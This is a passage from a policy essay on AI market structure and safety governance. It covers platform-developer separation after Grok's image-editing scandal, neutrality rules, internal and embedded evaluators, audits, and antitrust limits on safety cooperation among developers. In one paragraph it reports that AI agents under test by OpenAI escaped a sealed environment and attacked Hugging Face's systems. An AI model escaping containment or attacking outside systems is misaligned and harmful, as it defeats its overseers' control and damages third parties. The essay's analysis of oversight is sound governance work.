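| X has one supplier but can reject updates | Refuse it and keep the older version |
| X must accept updates or pay a penalty | Refuse it only if carrying it would cost more than the penalty |
| X receives a large share of Grok's revenue | Refuse it, but at nearly the same cost as a joint owner |
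| Musk controls both companies separately | Refuse it only if Musk agrees |

Separation would give X a real second veto only in the first two arrangements, and only if X could see the test results and expected to pay for some of the harm. Microsoft apparently tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, which suggests that even a written right to refuse may not be enough.

Much would also have depended on which company Musk sold. If he had kept X and sold Grok's developer, the managers who celebrated the surge in traffic would still have run X. A new owner might have been more cautious, but that benefit would have come from the change in management as well as from the separation.

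Separation would probably have made more difference once the pictures began to appear. X left image editing open to everyone for more than a week. An independent X with the right to switch off the tool would have lost only its own traffic by doing so, not a sister company's business. It might also have had to pay Grok's developer for every picture. Economists usually count such fees as a disadvantage of separation, because each company adds its own profit margin and people use the product less, but less use of this tool would have reduced the harm.

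None of this would have changed the separate Grok app. A developer that had lost its guaranteed place on X might also have offered the tool to other social networks.

Timing is a serious practical problem. The 1956 banking law gave companies two years to sell, but the image tool arrived only nine months after xAI bought X. Blocking the merger would not have helped, because Musk already controlled both companies. Preventing the combination would have required a law, in force in 2023, that barred Musk, as the owner of X, from founding an AI company. Such a law would have kept a new competitor out of a market that most supporters of separation consider too concentrated.

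### The costs and the supporters' replies

Separation would make it harder to test and fix the model and the platform together. The two companies would have to agree on each change, share users' data within the limits of privacy law, and avoid breaking competition law in their discussions.

Supporters of separation could reply that contracts can provide for this cooperation, as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did. The Grok case supports their argument, because common ownership did not produce the expected cooperation between X and xAI. Separation would do more harm at a company where the two sides work together well, as they seem to have done on Microsoft's image generator.

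The FCC's experience suggests that the loss of efficiency can be substantial. In the mid-1980s it concluded that keeping data processing in separate subsidiaries had imposed "significant costs on the public in decreased efficiency and innovation", and switched to rules on equal access. A federal appeals court twice ruled that the FCC had not properly justified the change. Khan accepts that a platform may invest less if it cannot enter neighbouring markets, but expects outside companies to invest more once they no longer fear that the platform will copy their products or make them hard to find. Khan also thinks outsiders are more likely to develop something radically new.

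Funding is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the businesses Khan discusses, because training a leading model costs so much. Google and Meta can pay for it out of advertising profits. Khan sees such transfers as a reason for separation, since they let a company use its power in one market to enter another. Khan also argues that start-ups would still find buyers, because separation would stop a platform from buying a company only if the purchase would make the platform a competitor of the businesses that depend on it.

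That reply is less convincing for a start-up that needs billions from investors before anyone buys it. Anthropic's position has improved since it objected in 2025, because it can now sell shares to the public. If Google sold its stake today, other investors would pay Google for the shares and Anthropic would not have to return any money. A sale that large could still lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

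Separation could also leave a developer too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which would weaken its incentive to test. Separation alone would not require the developer to carry insurance, but lawmakers could add that requirement.

The boundary between model and platform may not last. Once other companies offer their services inside a chatbot, its developer also owns a platform. A strict law might then forbid OpenAI to run both ChatGPT and the model behind it, which would make little sense to users. The FCC had a similar problem classifying services that both processed and transmitted data. Its 1971 definitions proved unworkable, and it replaced them in 1980.

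Khan's answer is to review any separation every two or three years. The FCC could revise its definitions fairly easily because its rules mostly required separate subsidiaries. But if a law forced Google to sell Android and regulators later decided they had drawn the boundary in the wrong place, Google could not simply take Android back.

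## Remedies that leave ownership in place

Lawmakers can amend a rule about a company's conduct far more easily than they can undo a forced sale. Without forcing a sale, they could require a platform owner to treat rivals as it treats itself, protect the company's own safety reviewers from pressure, or bring in outside reviewers. Equal treatment deals with owners that are too strict with rivals' models, while the other two measures mainly deal with owners that are too lenient with their own.

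### Equal terms for rivals

A non-discrimination rule lets one company own both the platform and the model developer but requires it to offer rivals equal terms. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) includes a similar sample US statute. Its idea comes from net neutrality, which stops broadband companies from blocking or slowing services that compete with their own.

Under the draft, a model developer may not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The developer's own applications and those of companies it invests in count as customers, and the developer may not favor them when computing power runs short. It also may not charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app's confidential business information to compete with that app. The draft also bans bundling a model with products the model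 doesn't need. Read literally, this might stop Google from selling Gemini with Gmail. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing or slowing service.

The draft protects companies that build on a model, so it covers Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf but not Meta's treatment of ChatGPT on WhatsApp. OpenAI wanted to reach Meta's users, not buy its model. The draft would partly cover SpaceX, which could not give Cursor better access to Grok than it gives competing coding tools. However, Cursor could still put Claude at the bottom of its list of models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, predicted before the purchase that Cursor and Grok's developer would have an incentive to favour each other. Preventing favouritism in both directions would require a second duty, on platforms.

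The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes such a duty on gatekeepers, and the Android order is based on it. But Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That depends on whether a start-up that OpenAI is about to buy is "similarly situated" to one that nobody is buying. Anthropic could also have pointed to its shortage of computing power, but giving the freed capacity to Claude Code would have been the favouritism the draft forbids.

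The safety exceptions need more work. Developers may refuse customers that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on US sanctions and security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also intend an exception for fraud, crime and security incidents, but their sample text mistakenly relieves developers of any duty to protect against these things instead of letting them refuse service on those grounds. Even if this were corrected, a developer that refused to supply a legal but reckless companion app for teenagers would have to persuade a court that the refusal was reasonable. So would Anthropic if an excluded company challenged its decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

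Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to introduce neutrality and prefer an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission could write the rule itself, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect lawsuits over its authority. Antitrust cases are slow and would bind one developer at a time. Developers have little reason to adopt neutrality voluntarily. The draft law leaves open which agency would enforce it and whether injured companies could sue. It also has no threshold for size or market share, so it would cover a new developer with ten customers as well as Google.

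These remedies do not make a model safer if the common standard is low. Suppose a platform owner admits rival assistants only if they resist 98% of attacks, while its own resists 90%, and a regulator then orders equal treatment. The owner can spend months improving its own assistant, or it can lower the requirement for everyone to 90% in an afternoon. If attackers make a million attempts on its assistant and a million on one rival's, 120,000 succeed before the order. That number falls to 40,000 if the owner improves its assistant, but could rise to 200,000 if the owner lowers the requirement and the rival stops paying for the extra protection.

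X could have complied with a non-discrimination rule in December 2025 by letting other developers' undressing tools onto the network too. An owner with a strong model is tempted instead to set a standard that only its own model can meet, which would also comply. The rule therefore needs a minimum safety standard from some other source. The Commission partly supplied one for Android when it let Google require certification, though Google sets the detailed requirements.

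### Reviewers inside the company

According to former employees, X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about AI-made sexual images, but X released the editing tool anyway. A more independent team would have a budget that product managers cannot cut and would report to the board instead of the executive in charge of the launch. Most importantly, no release could go ahead without the team's signature, because a manager in a hurry can proceed despite objections if reviewers have no power to block the release.

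A stronger internal review team would restore some of what a merger removes, because the company would again need a second approval. But that approval would come from employees rather than a separate company. A reviewer whom SpaceX pays partly in shares gains from a successful launch, much as the executive asking for it does. A stronger team also would not help rivals, and may even give the owner a more respectable reason to reject them.

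The main US commitment on internal review is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's developer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment
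- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for the board committees to meet by the same date.

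The Accord requires the team and the committee to see that the company fixes any problems, but it does not expressly let either of them stop a release. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the Accord seems to have no legal force, and that nothing released by early October gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing it. A board committee also provides little check where one person controls the board, as at SpaceX and Meta, so this layer of oversight is likely to be weakest at the two companies with the worst documented failures.

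The founders of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014 for about $650 million, sought much stronger protection because they did not think one company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, drawing on a book by Sebastian Mallaby, describes three years of negotiations under the code name "Project Mario". The founders wanted a semi-independent company with a nine-member oversight board. The investor Reid Hoffman offered $1 billion to support them if they left Google, but Sundar Pichai refused to let AI leave the core of the company, and co-founder Demis Hassabis eventually stopped pushing for independence.

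DeepMind's founders sought autonomy from Google and considered a legal structure that nonprofits use, but in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would instead review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

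Google later merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research unit. In August 2026 it abolished the post of DeepMind chief executive, and the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout* (2026), three engineers at the lab said it was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

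Google had a strong commercial reason to refuse, because the more its products relied on DeepMind's models, the more control it would have given up by letting the lab govern itself. Google also had the stronger financial position. Hassabis had estimated around the time of the sale that keeping up with the technology giants would take about $7 billion, seven times what Hoffman offered. A developer that depends on its parent for computing power has little bargaining power, so an independent review team probably needs the backing of a law or a regulator's order.

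The DeepMind case is an imperfect test, because the founders wanted a say over the future of a whole technology, which is much more than a veto over a chatbot's launch. Google also delayed Gemini 4 Argon's public release by thirteen days in 2026 without an independent DeepMind to insist on it, although Google could have refused the delay.

Whistleblower protection can support internal reviewers, since managers risk more by ignoring a warning that may become public. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but this covers only risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A warning about sexualised photographs would probably not qualify, although general labour law gives some protection to employees who report illegal conduct. Protection is also slow, and even if the engineer Devin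 Kim wins his suit over his dismissal from xAI, the verdict will come long after the releases he objected to.

### Government testers

The US government tests models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hatheway (2026) explains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, since it describes itself as the industry's main contact in government.

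The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* describes an order Trump signed in June 2026, under which developers can give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Participation is again voluntary. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump delayed signing that draft after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

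Unlike hired auditors, government testers don't depend on the developer for business, which is an advantage. But the June order is about cybersecurity, so a tester following it could examine Grok for a month without looking at how it alters photographs of women. A voluntary scheme also lets the least careful company stay out.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that each leading developer host a permanent team of outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts".

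In October, Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

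OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction helps prevent Apollo from publishing office rumours, but it also gives management some control over what worried staff can tell the public through an evaluator. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

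METR's record suggests that an invited reviewer can still disagree. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR may have raised its doubts privately sooner, but it did not publish the review until 8 May 2026, after Anthropic had released both Opus 4.6 and its successor.

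Six people also have a lot to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, so Krell is not a neutral source, but his point about the workload is hard to dispute.

A bigger limitation is that these arrangements do not yet test whether outsiders can restrain a platform owner that favours its own model, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI belongs to the owner of a platform like X, WhatsApp or Android. At SpaceX, an evaluator with access only to Grok's developer would miss the warnings from X's safety staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover the whole company and its procedures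 instead of individual models. They had other dangers in mind, such as sabotage by insiders, but the same approach would let an evaluator follow a warning from the platform to the developer and see who overruled it.

### Amodei's proposed law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for a law that would make much of this compulsory. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, and control the pace of development more generally. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government could block models it considers unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

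For a company that owns both a platform and a developer, the important addition is the power to block, because the chief executive could no longer overrule every reviewer. The principles do not cover rivals' access to platforms. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar think the plan is too weak and want a ban on AI that humans cannot control.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. His worry seems reasonable, since X's risk reports left Grok out.

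Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Otherwise, a lenient audit that reduces a company's liability could be worse than no audit. In the earlier example of a merged company, expected harm was 100 and the company's share of it was 60, so it released only models that earned more than 60. If passing an audit halved its share, it would release any approved model that earned more than 30.

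### Europe's experience with compulsory audits

Large platforms in the EU have had to pay for a yearly independent audit under the Digital Services Act since 2023. In 2026 many of the auditors declined to judge the areas where regulators suspected a problem. Scott and Jahangir found that KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protects minors, meets its transparency duties or lets users report illegal content. Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of Shein, an online marketplace, because the European Commission was investigating them and Deloitte could not get all the relevant information.

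KPMG and Deloitte are understandably cautious, since a regulator with better evidence may soon contradict them. But an auditor doesn't need the Commission's file to test whether a reporting button works. It could publish its own results and state that an investigation is open. If X's auditor follows KPMG and Deloitte, it will offer no opinion on Grok until the Commission's case ends.

Other auditors were tougher. FTI Consulting found that AliExpress, another marketplace, had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. It also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site. An auditor hired by a company can therefore report its failures, but the company can ignore the findings until a regulator acts.

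### Who picks and pays the auditor

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An important difference is that banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says, however, that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess.

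The Enron case in accounting shows what can happen without such remedies. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million in 2000 for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and it would have risked losing both fees if it had refused.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay for their own audits, but the act makes their independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditors, and it bars auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. It also set up a public board to inspect auditors' work.

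The White House Accord is only a partial remedy. Under it, board committees receive the auditors' reports, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor with an easy test. Licensing auditors would make that harder if a regulator inspected their work and could revoke the licence of any auditor that approved careless testing.

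A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor from a licensed list and paying it from a fund to which all developers contribute. An auditor would then not lose its next contract for failing a model. The main obstacle may be a shortage of qualified people. Hatheway notes that most researchers who can evaluate the best models work for the companies that build them. METR, unusually, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though Hatheway reports that developers have given it computing credits.

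### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Conflict addressed | Information needed | Power to stop a release | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality rule for developers | Unfair treatment of rival apps | Prices, speed and access for each customer | None | No safety standard; does not cover platforms |
| Equal terms on platforms | Strictness to rivals' models | How the owner treats its own model | None | Meta replaced its WhatsApp ban with a fee |
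| Independent internal team | Leniency to own model | Test results and platform data | Only if the company or a law grants it | Google refused DeepMind's independence |
| Whistleblower protection | Leniency to own model | What staff know | None | Kim alleges that xAI fired him |
| Hired auditor | Leniency to own model | Records the company provides | None under the Accord | EU auditors declined to judge areas under investigation |
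| Government testing | Leniency to own model | The model before release | None in the US so far | Voluntary and narrow; draft 90 days cut to 30 |
| Embedded evaluators | Leniency to own model | Internal systems and staff | None so far | METR's criticism came after the release |

A regulator could address both conflicts by having one outside body run the same attacks on the owner's assistant and on rivals' assistants, with the same pass mark for all. The owner then couldn't exempt its own model from the test or lower the mark for everyone. For Grok's image tool, that body would also have needed a pass mark for sexualised pictures of real people and the power to keep the tool off X until it passed.

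## How integration and separation affect coordination on safety

When X's safety staff see users misusing Grok, they need to tell Grok's developer. If the developer works out how users got around its safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from knowing, because the same method may work on their models. A law that separated platforms from developers would put X and Grok's developer in different companies, so antitrust law would apply to agreements between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's developer are already competitors, so separation would affect their cooperation only indirectly.

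### What changes in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires at least two independent parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single party.

Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing. When a former president of Regal set up a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the new company's machinery supplier, which cancelled the order. The competitor opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded about $2.5 million, which was tripled by law. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, reasoning that the two companies had "a complete unity of interest", so an agreement between them combined no economic power that had previously been separate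 (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

The Court admitted that this leaves a gap, because one large company can restrain trade as much as two smaller ones acting together. Section 2 of the act covers single companies, but only when they monopolise a market or threaten to. If SpaceX kept a competitor's image tool off X on a flimsy safety excuse, nobody could accuse X and Grok's developer of conspiring. If they were separate companies with an exclusive contract, a competitor could challenge the contract under Section 1. Separation would therefore expose both harmful and useful cooperation to lawsuits.

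In *Copperweld*, the Court left open what happens when a parent owns only part of a company, and the law on partial ownership is much less clear, according to *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*. Microsoft owns only a minority of OpenAI, so it can hardly rely on the decision. Separation would put X and Grok's developer in roughly the position Microsoft and OpenAI are in now.

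### A warning that delays a launch

Suppose X's safety staff discover, ten days before launch, that a new Grok image tool will undress people in photographs. They send examples to Grok's developer and ask for two more weeks. As long as SpaceX owns both X and the developer, the two teams can agree on any launch date. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to their agreement, even if the real reason for the delay is commercial.

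If X belonged to someone else, sending the warning would still be clearly lawful, because telling a supplier that its product is dangerous is not an agreement. The developer could also independently decide to wait, and X could independently decline to carry the tool. If they agreed on a new date, Section 1 could in theory apply, but postponing one product for safety while competing products stay on sale restrains very little trade.

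The legal risk grows when competitors are involved. If X bought image tools from three developers and got them all to promise not to launch before March, a court might see this as an agreement among competitors about release dates. X could avoid this by publishing its own safety requirement and letting each developer decide when to meet it. It should also avoid telling one developer about another's confidential launch plans.

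Deals between a platform company and a separate developer can end up in court. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming it had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026. Their complaint was about exclusivity, which is a much more natural target for an antitrust suit than a safety warning.

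Separation would probably create bigger practical problems than legal ones. X would need a contract that named a contact at the developer, set a deadline for answering urgent reports, and let X switch off a function without the developer's permission. But common ownership did not solve these problems at X either. Privacy law could also make it harder to share usage data after separation. X might have to remove users' names before sending their prompts to the developer, which would make it harder to trace one person's repeated abuse.

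Separation could make a developer more willing to share test results with a platform, because a platform with no models of its own could not use them to improve a rival product. OpenAI has reason to be careful about what it shows Microsoft, which now builds competing models.

### What competing developers can share

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says developers could cooperate directly by testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme. Felstead names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI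 as its members, but not Grok's developer.

The antitrust risk of discussions between AI developers depends mostly on the subject. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they didn't share information about prices, customers or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. It considers discussions of capabilities, release timing and the pace of development much riskier, because developers compete on them.

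| Exchange | Platform and its supplier | Competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an attack, flaw or accident | Plainly lawful | Generally lawful |
| Methods of testing and defence | Plainly lawful | Generally lawful if commercial plans stay out |
| Delay to one product's launch | Normally lawful | Risky |
| Slower development of new models | Normally lawful for the supplier's own models | Riskiest |

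### Racing to the precipice

A joint slowdown is legally risky, but it may be the most important kind of cooperation if developers are cutting back on safety to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

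A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Taking fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

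*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
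|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When µ is 5, capability matters far more than dropping precautions, so the risk is lower.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. In the table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%.

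Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk. Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind. Even so, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own when µ = 1 in the table, though less safe when µ = 5.

The information in this model is about capability, not safety flaws. A developer that warns competitors about a new attack reveals little about how soon it will finish its next model, but one that shares its training results may reveal a lot. The exchanges that worry antitrust lawyers are therefore often the ones that could intensify a race.

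A joint slowdown is harder to arrange when developers don't exchange information, because each wants to know that the others are keeping their promise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust more difficult. One solution would be for outside evaluators to inspect every developer and tell the others only whether it had complied.

The model describes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release competing products every few months and several of them survive. It also assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the winner hoped to gain. That might be true of a catastrophe, but most of the harm from the Grok images fell on other people. The percentages illustrate how the risks change and are not forecasts.

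### Does separation add racers?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would mean combining developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Separating a developer from a platform would not change the number of teams, *n*. If Google sold Android, for example, there would still be one developer of Gemini.

Separation could add developers indirectly. An independent WhatsApp might carry assistants from small companies, some of which might earn enough to train leading models. A platform that had lost its in-house model might also fund a new developer to avoid depending on Google or OpenAI. If either route increased the number of teams from four to five, with µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and no information, the modelled risk would rise from 50% to 60%. But most new assistants would probably run on an existing developer's model and so would not add a team.

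Separation could also reduce the number of developers. Meta pays for its models out of advertising profits, and a separate Meta AI might not find investors willing to replace that money. Separation might change enmity too, but the direction is unclear. An independent Gemini developer that fell behind could lose its whole business, while Google would still have Search. But Google could lose users of both Search and Gemini to a rival's AI.

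### Shares in a competitor

Shareholdings between competitors should reduce enmity. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it gains something when Anthropic does well. If shareholdings lowered enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.8 for each of two uninformed teams, with µ = 1, the risk in the model would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

Google's stake in Anthropic probably gives it only a small incentive to delay a release for safety. If Google delayed a Gemini release and lost $100 million in profit, and Anthropic gained $60 million of it, Google's stake would rise in value by about $8 million, which would offset little of the loss. Anthropic gets no matching benefit from slowing down unless it holds shares in Google.

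A stake in an AI developer can still affect the investing company's results. aicentral reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. An executive whose company has that much at risk in a competitor may be less willing to start a price war with it.

The trouble with relying on shareholdings for safety is that Google would recover the same $8 million whether it delayed Gemini for more testing or to keep prices high. The shareholdings make both kinds of restraint slightly cheaper, without any agreement that a court could examine under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

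Investors may also get information from developers. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, summarises a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission on partnerships between cloud companies and developers. The commission found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies access to technical and business information, along with some rights of control and exclusivity, but it did not call them illegal. Such access could help an investor notice a safety problem early, but it could also show a competitor how fast the developer is progressing. A separation law would remove both effects if it covered minority stakes, but not if it covered only control.

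### The 2026 dispute over safety cooperation

American companies have had little official guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' guidelines on the subject. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began asking for ideas for a replacement in February 2026. As of July they had not issued one, according to aicentral.

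The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that, under those guidelines, the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20% of the market. Anthropic alone had a larger share than that among business users in early 2026. The International Center for Law and Economics has proposed a limit of 25% for joint research, which would also exclude the leading developers.

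On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sealed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wanted the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman publicly supported the call for a slower pace the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

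Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies. They allege that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own, according to a longer version of the same Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026). They also claim that the coordination began to form in July, when employees of several developers signed a statement asking the government to support a global slowdown.

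The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Four executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and asking for government action is different from making a private deal. In November the judge refused to let Grok's developer separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, but that ruling did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

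Regulators were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the big developers from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the department was considering updating its 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

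Supporters of legal protection argue that fear of a lawsuit, even one they would win, is enough to stop cautious companies from cooperating. Lawfare calls this effect dangerous in an industry that already has reasons to cut corners on safety. The argument is plausible, but developers have cooperated without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI said in September that it had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cited a Bloomberg report that the same three companies were working together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Antitrust law evidently did not deter them from cooperating to protect their business.

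A joint slowdown is harder to defend than either of those projects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protection for joint research would cover it only partly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI because developers had shown that their incentives do not lead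 them to avoid the risks.

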